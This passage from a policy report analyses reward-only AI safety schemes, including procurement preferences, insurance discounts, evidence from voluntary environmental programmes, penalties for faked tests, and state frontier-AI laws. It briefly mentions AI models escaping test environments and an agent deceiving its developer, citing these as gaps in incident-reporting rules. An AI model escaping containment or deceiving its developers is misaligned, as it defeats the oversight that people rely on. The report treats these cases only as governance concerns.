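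The preference may cost the non-participant money even in the other tender, because it lowers the highest price at which the firm could still win from about $12.1 million to about $10.5 million. Bidders rarely know how far ahead they are, so the real loss is probably smaller than the difference.

Preferences are unusually easy to check because the agency can rescore each tender without the 5 points and see whether the winner changes. Rescoring won't show whether non-participants lowered their prices or decided not to bid, so the agency should also record how many non-participants bid before and after the preference began.

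A preference can accidentally become a requirement. If an agency rejects any bid that scores below 3 out of 5 for safety, and only bids with a certificate can score above 2, firms that stay out cannot win. The agency can avoid this by accepting equivalent evidence, such as a developer's own test results. EU purchasing law already requires public buyers that ask for a particular label to accept other labels that meet equivalent requirements. Contractors can create a similar problem when they choose which model to build into a product. If a bid earns 5 points for using a certified developer's model, they may stop considering models from uncertified developers.

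#### Arbel's Safety Charter

Arbel's AI Safety Charter would give developers that lead on safety "priority consideration" in purchasing. He compares the charter to Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its spending to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines.

Arbel doesn't define priority consideration. It could mean a few extra points for participants or a rule for breaking ties in their favour, which would leave non-participants a fair chance. It could also mean that officials look at other bids only when no participant is suitable, which would almost make participation a condition of winning the contract.

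The charter's faster security clearances could also exclude non-participants. Suppose a tender requires staff with security clearances within six months. If participants wait four months for a clearance and everyone else waits twelve, only participants can compete. Whether this leaves non-participants below their baseline depends on how the government speeds up the process. If it hires more vetting staff, non-participants may still wait twelve months, as before, but if it moves participants to the front of the queue, everyone else waits longer.

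To show the government's buying power, Arbel cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over the limits Anthropic placed on military uses of its models. The dispute is also a warning, because a buyer with that much power can punish a developer for its safety rules as well as reward it for them.

#### Existing purchasing rules

Some American purchasing rules set conditions for government contracts. Under the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, a company must have reached the certification level specified in a contract to win it. This makes sense for protecting military data, since one careless contractor can expose it. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to include requirements for truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for large language models. Neither rule rewards the kind of AI safety practice Arbel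 has in mind, but both show that agencies already use contracts to set standards for technology companies.

Buyers can more easily defend requiring a safety practice when it protects them directly. An agency that needs a secure model can reasonably reject an insecure one, whether or not a scheme exists. It has a weaker case for rejecting a secure model because the developer declined to join a scheme that rewards research on other risks.

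### Insurance discounts and conditions of cover

Insurers can encourage safer practices by charging careful customers less, or by requiring customers to document, test and monitor their AI systems. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) reports that speakers at a RAND panel in October 2024 described both methods as useful. The panel included an executive from an insurers' trade association.

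#### When a discount reflects risk

Suppose developers in a safety scheme each have a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million claim, and developers outside it each have a 1.5% chance. An insurer would expect to pay out $1 million a year for each participant and $1.5 million for each non-participant. If it adds 30% for its costs and profit, it would charge each participant $1.3 million and each non-participant $1.95 million. The $650,000 discount reflects the difference in risk.

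It can still leave non-participants worse off than before. If the insurer previously couldn't tell the two groups apart, and they were equal in number, it would have charged everyone $1.625 million. The scheme lets the insurer separate them, so each non-participant pays $325,000 more. For a non-participant that is riskier, this only removes a subsidy that safer firms had been paying. But a careful non-participant with a 1% risk also pays the higher price, unless the insurer assesses it individually. A $200,000 inspection would be worthwhile for that developer, because it would save $650,000 a year.

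Insurers probably can't yet measure the difference in risk between participants and non-participants from claims alone. If an insurer covers 20 developers in each group, it should expect about two claims from the participants and three from the others over ten years, a gap that chance could easily produce. An early discount therefore rests mostly on judgement about which precautions work. That judgement may be sound, but a reviewer should ask the insurer to explain it.

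Participants may also get an insurance discount because they are harder to sue successfully. For example, if a participant's expected claims are $1 million a year and the scheme gives it a presumption of care that halves its chance of losing in court, its expected claims fall to $500,000. This would happen even if it injured as many people as before, so a lower premium would not be evidence that it is safer.

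#### When a certificate becomes a condition of cover

An insurer may find it cheaper to refuse uncertified developers than to assess them. For example, a small developer might want $1 million of cover and have a 1.5% chance of claiming all of it. With a 30% markup on the expected claim of $15,000, the premium is $19,500, which leaves $4,500 for the insurer's costs and profit. Even a $10,000 review would cost more than that. A certificate costs the insurer nothing, so it may cover only developers that have one. Small firms are therefore the most likely to need to join.

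This matters most when a firm can't operate without insurance. A large laboratory may be able to pay its own claims, but a start-up often needs liability cover because its customers require it. Similarly, if a government agency requires every bidder to have insurance, and every insurer requires a safety certificate, firms can't bid without the certificate, even though no official decided to require it.

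The scheme's designer can't easily control private insurers, but there are ways to reduce the pressure:

- The government can publish the technical requirements behind the certificate, so that insurers can ask for a particular precaution instead of membership. Many cyber insurers, for instance, require customers to use multi-factor authentication, which any business can install.
- It can help to pay for inspections of small non-participants.
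- It can avoid making AI liability insurance compulsory until insurers offer cover to firms outside the scheme.

Insurers will sometimes refuse cover for reasons unrelated to the scheme. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. If an insurer excludes AI risks for all its customers, a non-participant that can't get cover isn't being penalised for staying out.

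### Signs for a reviewer to monitor

A reviewer needs records from before the scheme began as well as comparisons between participants and non-participants. The most useful signs are:

| Sign | What to compare | When it suggests a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and audits | Questions and days of inspection per firm | Non-participants face more than before, with no incident or missing document to explain it |
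| Fines | Fines for similar breaches | Fines on non-participants rise after the scheme starts |
| Tender exclusions | Tenders that require participation, and whether they accept equivalent evidence | Agencies reject non-participants that meet the technical requirement |
| Tender results | Winners with and without the preference | The preference decides many contracts, or non-participants stop bidding |
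| Refusals of cover | Refusals among firms with similar products and claims | Insurers refuse non-participants without assessing them |
| Premiums | Prices before and after the scheme, and the insurer's reasons for the gap | Careful non-participants pay more and can't get an individual assessment |

Raw audit rates can suggest a penalty for staying out when the difference comes from missing documents. Suppose a regulator audits 7 of 20 participants (35%) and 5 of 10 non-participants (50%), but the gap disappears when the reviewer separates firms that failed to file a required document from firms that filed everything.

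| | Participants audited | Non-participants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a document | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Nothing missing | 3 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 7 of 20 | 5 of 10 |

Among both participants and non-participants, the regulator audited 80% of the firms with a missing document and 20% of the rest. The overall audit rates differ only because missing documents were more common among non-participants. The reviewer should still check whether the law required those documents, because if only the scheme did, the regulator was auditing firms for staying out.

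With so few firms, a single audit can change the rates greatly, so the reviewer should also read the regulator's stated reasons in individual cases. Asking new participants why they joined would help too. If most mention the reward, the scheme is working as intended, but if many say they couldn't get insurance or bid for contracts without joining, then joining is no longer voluntary for them.

Publishing these figures could expose non-participants, especially when there are only one or two of them. Regulators and insurers could give the reviewer details of each firm in confidence, and the reviewer could publish only totals large enough to hide individual firms. The EU has less reason to hide who signed, since the Commission already publishes the list. It could report how many questions it put to signatories and non-signatories, and why, without revealing anyone's answers.

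## Measuring what a reward-only scheme achieves and leaves uncovered

A government could keep every promise to the firms that stay out of a reward-only scheme and still do little for safety. The number of participants is a poor measure of success because it doesn't show how much harm the participating firms cause or what they would have done without the scheme.

### The coverage calculation

A better measure combines three estimates:

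reduction in total expected harm = coverage × effect of the practice × additionality.

Suppose participants cause 60% of the expected harm and the practice cuts a firm's harm by 30%. Suppose also that participants had already planned half of the safety work, so additionality is 50%. The scheme then reduces total expected harm by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9%.

To put this in units, suppose AI would cause 100 units of harm a year if nobody followed the practice, with 60 of them coming from participants. The practice prevents 18 units, but participants would have prevented 9 of those without the scheme. The scheme therefore reduces harm from 91 units to 82. (Measured against the 91 units, the reduction is 9.9%, so a reviewer should say which total they are using.)

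The three estimates will all be rough, and multiplying them compounds their errors. If coverage is between 40% and 80%, the effect between 10% and 50%, and additionality between 20% and 80%, the reduction could be from 0.8% to 32%.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose one participant causes 50 units of harm and had already planned all of the work, while another causes 10 units and had planned none of it. Average additionality is 50%, so the formula still gives 9%, but the scheme has prevented only 30% of the second firm's 10 units, or 3% of the total. If the larger firm had been the one with no plans, the figure would be 15%. The reviewer should therefore calculate the figure for each firm and add up the results. Using the average is more likely to overstate the scheme's effect than to understate it, because joining requires the least extra work from firms that already do what the scheme rewards.

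In an earlier example, a reward of $13 million per developer attracted three developers and cost $39 million in total. If that scheme cut harm by 9%, the harm prevented would exceed the payments only if total expected harm was above about $433 million.

### When risky users move elsewhere

Some safety practices work by turning dangerous users away. A participant might block a fraudster who then opens an account with a non-participant, so some of the harm still happens. The fraudster may do more damage at the non-participant if its safeguards are weaker.

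The table shows what remains of the 9% reduction if all of it comes from blocking such users.

| Share of the prevented harm that moves | Users do the same damage elsewhere | Users do twice the damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% |
| One-third | 6% | 3% |
| Two-thirds | 3% | −3% |

In the worst case, the scheme increases total harm because people who want to misuse a participant's model switch to a competitor's. This problem is specific to misuse. If a participant prevents its own model from escaping a test environment, a competitor's model doesn't become more likely to escape.

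A buyers' credit may raise coverage by drawing ordinary customers towards participants, and non-participants may copy the safety techniques that participants publish. But a subsidy may also bring new developers into the market. A reviewer therefore has to track harm across the whole industry, including firms that didn't exist when the scheme began.

### When one firm could cause a catastrophe

If nine participants each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and one non-participant has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 2.9%. If the scheme cuts every participant's risk by 30%, the total is still about 2.6%. Even if the participants eliminated their risk, the non-participant would have an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years.

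Preventing some ordinary harms is worthwhile even if others continue, and the same is true of catastrophes that society can recover from. But if a firm outside the scheme causes an irreversible catastrophe, the participants' good safety record will matter little.

Nobody could judge this scheme by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened, because the chance of one within ten years would be 25% without the scheme and 23% with it. Wildeford contrasts this with the 1911 collapse of Pennsylvania's Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Engineers and legislators could learn from that failure because most people survived it. AI safety reviewers have to rely on earlier signs, such as near misses or whether testers can still get a model to help with a weapon, even though nobody knows exactly how those signs relate to the chance of a catastrophe.

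### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran one of the closest historical equivalents of a reward-only scheme, the 33/50 programme. In 1991 it began writing to chief executives to ask that their companies cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The programme was named after its national goals, a 33% cut from 1988 levels by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995.

According to Vidovic and Khanna's *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), companies faced no penalty for declining the EPA's invitation to join its voluntary pollution abatement programme or for dropping out later. Participants received certificates, a mention in the EPA's reports and the chance to share information about cleaner technology. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the EPA's description of the programme as "enforcement neutral", meaning that firms that stayed out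 would get no special scrutiny.

The programme covered a much larger share of the targeted emissions than of the companies. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, counted just over 1,200 participants and more than 6,800 non-participants. About 15% of the companies had joined, and they produced about 62% of the targeted emissions. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes the same pattern within individual industries.

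The EPA reported that emissions had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule, but it measured the fall from 1988, three years before the programme began. GAO found that about 40% of the 595 million pounds of reductions that companies reported up to 1992 came before the launch, and that non-participants made about 26%. Depending on how far those two shares overlap, participants' reductions after the launch made up between 34% and 60% of the total, or roughly 200 million to 360 million pounds. That is the most the programme could have achieved directly, and some of it would have happened anyway. Companies also substantially cut their releases of chemicals that the programme didn't target, which suggests that changes in production may have been responsible. The National Academies point out that a company that switched chemicals for purely technical reasons would also have counted as a success.

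Comparing participants with non-participants removes trends that affect both groups equally. But the result depends heavily on which firms the researcher compares, as these figures from Vidovic and Khanna show.

| Fall in releases of the 17 chemicals, 1991 to 1995 | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded companies in their sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
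| Facilities owned by participating companies in their sample | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All facilities owned by participating companies | 52.3% | 39.5% |

If participants would have made the same cuts as the second row's non-participants without the programme, then 30.4 points of their 41.8% cut would have happened anyway. Additionality would be about 27%, which would reduce the 9% in the first example to about 5%. With the first row's figures, additionality would be zero.

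Vidovic and Khanna used a statistical model of 2,034 facilities that allowed for past emissions and differences in regulatory and local pressure. They found no reduction in emissions that they could attribute to a facility joining the programme. Their method may understate the programme's effect, because the non-participating facilities belonged to companies that had joined. If a parent company had promised to cut emissions, its managers may have pressed every facility to help.

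Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, compared whole companies and concluded that emissions fell because of a trend independent of the EPA's 33/50 programme. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, included facilities owned by companies outside the programme and found that participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster than the others, although the effect was weaker in company-level data.

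The disagreement is hard to settle because firms chose for themselves whether to join, which creates selection bias. Participants were larger polluters on average, so they may have had more cheap reductions available. They had also made larger cuts than non-participants before the programme began, and may have continued to do so without it. Either would make the programme look more effective than it was. But companies that had already made their easy cuts would find further ones harder, which would make the programme look less effective.

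The evidence from 33/50 suggests that recognition alone had a modest effect at best. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a $7 million reward, because the companies in 33/50 received no money.

### Responsible Care

Every member of the American chemical industry's trade association had to adopt Responsible Care when it began in 1989. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress.

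King and Lenox examined 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and sector. The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same sectors, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the association's advice and the protection of a good reputation.

The earlier finding that members improved more slowly than non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test has little power because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study supports the claim that members improved no faster than non-members more strongly than the claim that the programme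 made them worse.

Improvement across the industry sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's total benefit, some of which came from extra pressure on non-members.

The results for accidents are more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. To deal with selection, they used the pressure that regulators put on companies over pollution, which made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but, they argue, did not itself affect accidents at its plants. They estimate that the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

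They also matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, which gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would be about 15% if the underlying accident rate was the same. Even this smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how they corrected for selection, but both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents.

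Members may have done better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a weak reward is more likely to work for AI failures that hurt the developer, such as a leak of its model, than for those that mainly hurt others.

The association made third-party certification compulsory for members from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on average emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, although accidents are rare, so a modest effect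 would be hard to detect. Still, these results are a warning for AI schemes that depend on outside auditors. An auditor may confirm that a company has a system for reducing harm without finding out whether the harm has fallen.

The programme also helped its members. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry created the programme. Members would value this even if the programme had only improved the industry's image.

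The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes the programme's results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. A reviewer can't interpret that figure without knowing how non-members' emissions changed over the same period.

### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

Worksites that earn a flag from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages, according to Arbel.

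The industry average is a poor comparison because OSHA admits a worksite to the main level of the programme only if its injury rate is already below that average. Suppose half of an industry's worksites have two injuries per 100 workers a year and the other half have six, so the average is four. If only the safer half can join, participants will be 50% below the average before the programme has changed anything.

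Worksites must also maintain a low injury rate to keep the flag, which gives managers a reason not to record minor injuries. Some worksites qualify after a lucky period, so their rates would tend to rise later even if their safety practices stayed the same.

The 50% figure may still be useful to someone looking for a safe employer, because OSHA sends a team to inspect each applicant. The programme may also prevent injuries before a worksite joins, if managers improve safety to qualify. A study that started on the date of admission would miss that benefit. A fairer test would follow worksites from when they decided to apply and compare them with similar worksites that applied a few years later.

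A 2007 review in Resources of several voluntary environmental programmes found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvements. It concluded that such programmes are hard to justify where a government wants major changes in behaviour. The accident results for Responsible Care suggest that conclusion is too pessimistic for some harms, but the older programmes give little reason to expect recognition alone to transform an industry.

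### Finding a comparison group for AI developers

Researchers could study 33/50 and Responsible Care in such detail because thousands of American factories had to report their toxic releases whether or not they joined. AI has no equivalent public data, and only about ten companies build the most advanced models, too few for sophisticated statistics to be much use.

The reviewer can get better evidence by planning ahead:

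- Before announcing the scheme, the government can ask developers for their safety budgets and testing plans for the next two years. Once developers know about the reward, they have a reason to understate what they had already planned.
- Outside testers can run the same tests on every publicly available model, so the reviewer doesn't need non-participants' cooperation. Publishing only group averages would avoid turning the tests into a penalty for staying out.
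- If the budget covers only some applicants in the first year, the government can choose them by lottery and compare them with those that have to wait.
- Participants can report which new precautions they took, as well as their results. The EPA didn't require this in 33/50 because it wanted to keep paperwork light, so it couldn't tell how companies had made their cuts.

The lottery would work best for a scheme with many small participants. It would be a bad idea to make the developer of the most dangerous model wait a year to improve the study.

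### What AI companies have done with their promises

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. The government offered no reward, so the commitments can't show how well a reward works, but they give some idea of how companies behave when nobody enforces a commitment.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment, and the average score was about 53%. A company that protects its models well but keeps the details secret would score badly, so the missing 47% doesn't necessarily mean broken promises. Some companies were already testing their models in 2023, so the commitments may not have caused all the practices that earned points. To estimate how much the commitments changed what companies did, a reviewer would need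 scores from before the commitments and scores for similar companies that never signed.

The commitments also left out many models. For the first seven signatories, they covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. For the eight companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. A company could therefore keep every commitment without doing anything about the models it was already selling.

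The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, but companies have made further promises. According to Wildeford, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published or updated safety policies around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. This is evidence that public pressure can make companies write down what they will do.

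A company may find it harder to keep a promise that uses resources it needs elsewhere. Arbel notes that OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but later left the team with only 1% to 2%.

Of the six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026, five had also signed the 2023 commitments.

| | Signed in 2023 | Did not sign in 2023 |
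|---|---|---|
| Signed in September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | xAI |
| Did not sign in September 2026 | Adobe, Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, among others |

Some companies may not have signed the accord because the White House didn't invite them, rather than because they refused. Some absences also matter more than others. Microsoft and Amazon build some of their own models but also sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the accord may cover some of the harm that reaches the public through them. The six signatories are all American, and the accord covers nothing that Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral AI builds.

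The accord also came with no reward. If the signatories hire auditors as they promised, a reviewer will find it hard to tell whether the accord was the reason, because the government's AI task force has also told frontier developers to hire them.

### What rewards are unlikely to reach

Some of the gaps in a reward-only scheme lower its coverage, while others make the practice less effective among firms that have joined.

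Foreign developers mostly lower the scheme's coverage. An American tax credit doesn't help a company that pays no American tax, and a preference in American government contracts won't influence a company that can't win them. A buyers' credit reaches more foreign companies. Arbel points out that Korean appliance makers and Chinese solar-panel producers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. But a buyers' credit doesn't affect a foreign developer that gives its model away, even if criminals use the model against Americans.

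Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can cause harm even when their developer has joined the scheme. Other people can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Suppose half of participants' expected harm comes from such altered copies, on which the rewarded safeguard has no effect. The practice then cuts participants' harm by 15% instead of 30%, and the scheme reduces total harm by 4.5% instead of 9%. Testing before release is more useful for these models, provided the developer will withhold a model that fails.

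Small firms that can't afford to qualify may each add little to the total harm, but if 100 of them each cause 0.1 units, together they cause 10 of the 100 units. A single small firm can also be dangerous on its own if it builds a specialised model, such as one that designs biological molecules.

Internal use before release is easy to overlook because many rewards, such as a buyers' credit or a purchasing preference, apply only to models that customers can buy. If a developer uses a new model inside the company for six months before applying for a certificate, the scheme doesn't cover those six months. The escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments, for example, didn't depend on any sale. A research credit could pay for better security during development, but the government would have to define the practice to include unreleased models.

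The last gap is practices that cost more than any plausible reward. The clearest example is a long pause in development. If a delay costs a leading developer $9 million a day in sales, as estimated earlier, a 90-day delay would cost it about $800 million. The developer could also lose its lead, which might be worth far more.

Anthropic's experience suggests that this pressure affects even companies that take safety seriously. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new condition fits the race models, in which a developer that slows down alone loses the prize. But this is only one company, and it may have had other reasons, such as doubts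 about whether it could tell when its safeguards were adequate.

A government could reduce what developers lose by pausing if it paid the reward only when every leading developer paused at once, since none would then fall behind the others. But this would let any one of them block the scheme, and a developer abroad could still use the 90 days to catch up.

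## Adding penalties that do not fall on the choice to stay out

Rewards alone will miss some of the most dangerous developers, but a government can add penalties without punishing firms for declining to join. It can penalise participants that break their promises. It can also set minimum duties for every developer and reserve the rewards for those that do more.

### Penalising broken promises

In Han and colleagues' race model, punishing only developers that break a pledge avoids holding back low-risk work. How large the punishment must be depends on how often the government catches them.

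Suppose a scheme pays a developer $10 million a year to run tests that cost $4 million. A developer that fakes the tests saves the $4 million, and the government has a 20% chance of catching it. If the only punishment is losing the reward, cheating costs an expected $2 million, so the developer gains $2 million by cheating. An extra sanction S removes that gain when

0.2 × (10 + S) = 4, which gives S = 10.

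The developer needs a sanction of more than $10 million to prefer honesty. The figure changes quickly with the chance of detection.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Expected loss of reward | Extra sanction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $30 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $10 million |
| 40% | $4 million | None |

A $10 million sanction doesn't deter a firm that joins only to cheat. Suppose the tests would cost another developer $12 million, so it would never join honestly. If it joins and fakes everything, it has an 80% chance of keeping $10 million and a 20% chance of losing $10 million, for an average gain of $6 million. The sanction would have to reach $40 million to remove that gain.

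Heavy sanctions can also keep honest firms out, because assessors make mistakes. If the tests cost a third developer $9 million, it gains $1 million by joining honestly. With a $10 million sanction and a 5% chance that an assessor wrongly finds a breach, it risks losing $20 million, made up of the $10 million benefit of joining and the sanction. Its expected loss from mistakes is therefore 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million, which cancels the gain. With a $40 million sanction, the expected loss rises to $2.5 million and the developer stays out.

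Improving inspections avoids this problem. If the chance of catching a cheat rose to 50%, a $10 million sanction would remove the gain from cheating for all three developers. For example, an assessor could repeat a random sample of the tests, and the law could protect employees who report fraud. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation of the Act or a serious danger to the public.

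Inspectors can also focus on participants that have cheated before. Innes and Sam describe a 1988 theory by Harrington that low fines can still deter firms if regulators concentrate on those with bad records. In a reward scheme, a participant would face more inspections after a breach, and nothing would change for firms that never joined.

The existing penalties for faking tests depend on whether the reward is a grant or a tax credit. Under the federal False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss. A developer that faked its tests to get a $10 million grant could therefore owe $30 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is $6 million, which is more than the developer saved by faking the tests. But the Act doesn't cover tax claims. The civil penalty for tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, so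 faking a $10 million credit would cost $17.5 million if detected, including repayment of the credit. The expected cost is then $3.5 million, slightly too little to deter the developer unless it also fears prosecution.

Some cheats deceive customers as well as the government, for instance by advertising a certificate they have lost. Rules against deception affect a non-participant only if it lies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and California's Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

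A start-up may be unable to pay a large penalty, so the scheme could require a deposit from each participant or hold back the reward until an assessor has checked the work. Ball's certifiers could withdraw a certificate, but this takes away only the reward, so it works best when inspectors catch most cheats.

### Minimum duties in state law

Penalties for broken promises affect only developers that made promises, whereas a minimum duty, like those in the EU's AI Act, applies to developers whether or not they join the scheme.

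Three American states have passed such laws. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says they appear to be intentionally coordinated. The details below come from California's Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
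|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The California and New York laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours, but both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious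 injury.

New York also requires large developers to register, imposes a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file, and charges them for the cost of administering the law. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November.

In Illinois, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a firm first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Before the governor signed the bill, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* reported that auditors would check whether a company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps.

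These fines are small for a leading laboratory. California's bill originally capped fines at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Even that is only about what a leading developer might lose in sales by delaying a release for a day. The attorney general might treat each missed step as a separate violation, and a finding that a developer broke the law could hurt it in other lawsuits. Still, the fines are more likely to make developers publish documents on time than postpone a profitable release.

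The laws also give developers a reason to promise less. California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is less legally risky than a precise one. A developer can also lawfully weaken a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. New York asks developers to describe their practices "in detail", which may limit vagueness, but neither law sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

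### What the duties reach and what they leave out

The state laws close some of the gaps in a reward-only scheme.

| Gap | What the California and New York laws do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers that won't join | Require a public safety framework | Developers choose how strict it is |
| Models in internal use | Require regular summaries of the risks, usually every quarter | The summaries are confidential |
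| Foreign developers | New York covers models deployed or operating in the state | A company with no American assets may ignore a fine |
| Open-weight models | Require risk information by the time of release | Nobody can recall altered copies |
| Small or specialised developers | Give smaller frontier developers lighter duties | Specialised models, such as those for biology, fall outside the definition |
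| Long pauses in development | Nothing | Neither law lets the state block a dangerous model |

Both laws require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the main fines apply only to large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue could fail to report a serious incident without facing a fine under those provisions. California's legislature acknowledged in the Act that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that it may have to pass more legislation.

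The definition of an incident leaves another gap. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and attacks another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer may not have to report it. The main exception is an agent that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the law excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. California's legislature narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

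Reporting near misses is therefore a good thing to reward. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a similar problem in Europe. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and the institute suggests this may be partly because the scope of the legal duty to report is unclear. It recommends reading the duty more broadly and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

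### Rewarding only what goes beyond the minimum

A minimum duty can also make rewards cheaper. The developer in the first section had a net cost of $6 million for its full testing programme. If a law required tests that made up $3 million of this cost, a reward of just over $3 million would persuade the developer to do the rest. A firm that did only the minimum would be $3 million worse off than before the law, but participants would pay the same $3 million, so the loss wouldn't come from staying out.

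But if the legislature exempts participants from the duty, the $3 million penalty would fall only on firms that stayed out. A safer provision would let any developer comply in another way that is at least as strict. California and New York can accept reports made under equivalent federal rules, and Illinois has a similar process that also covers risk reduction and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

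The reward must also change when the legal minimum does. From 2028, a tax credit for an annual audit would pay the largest developers for work that Illinois already requires. The credit would need to cover something more demanding than a check of whether the developer followed its own framework, such as letting an outside assessor test a model for dangerous abilities.

### The threat of a later mandate

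A government can also encourage firms to join by warning that the practice may become compulsory. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) compares this approach with a subsidy. In its model, a regulator and a polluting firm negotiate how much the firm will cut its emissions, and the firm knows that the legislature may impose a rule if the talks fail.

The firm agrees if the voluntary programme costs less than the mandate it expects. Suppose a developer could run a set of tests for $12 million, but a mandate would cost it $20 million because the rules would be less flexible. If joining removes the threat, the government needs to offer a reward of more than

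12 − 20 × chance of a mandate.

| Chance of a mandate if the developer refuses | Expected cost of the mandate | Reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $12 million |
| 20% | $4 million | $8 million |
| 40% | $8 million | $4 million |
| 60% | $12 million | None |

A threat costs taxpayers less than a reward, but it achieves less when it is weak. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), an earlier working paper, finds that a firm generally cuts more pollution when a mandate is more likely. With one firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both the firm and the regulator. With several firms, an agreement is less likely because each would prefer to let the others prevent the mandate.

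Suppose ten developers face a 40% chance of the $20 million mandate, and each one that joins reduces that chance by four percentage points. Joining is then worth only $0.8 million to a developer as protection against the mandate, so the government would still have to offer each one more than $11.2 million to join.

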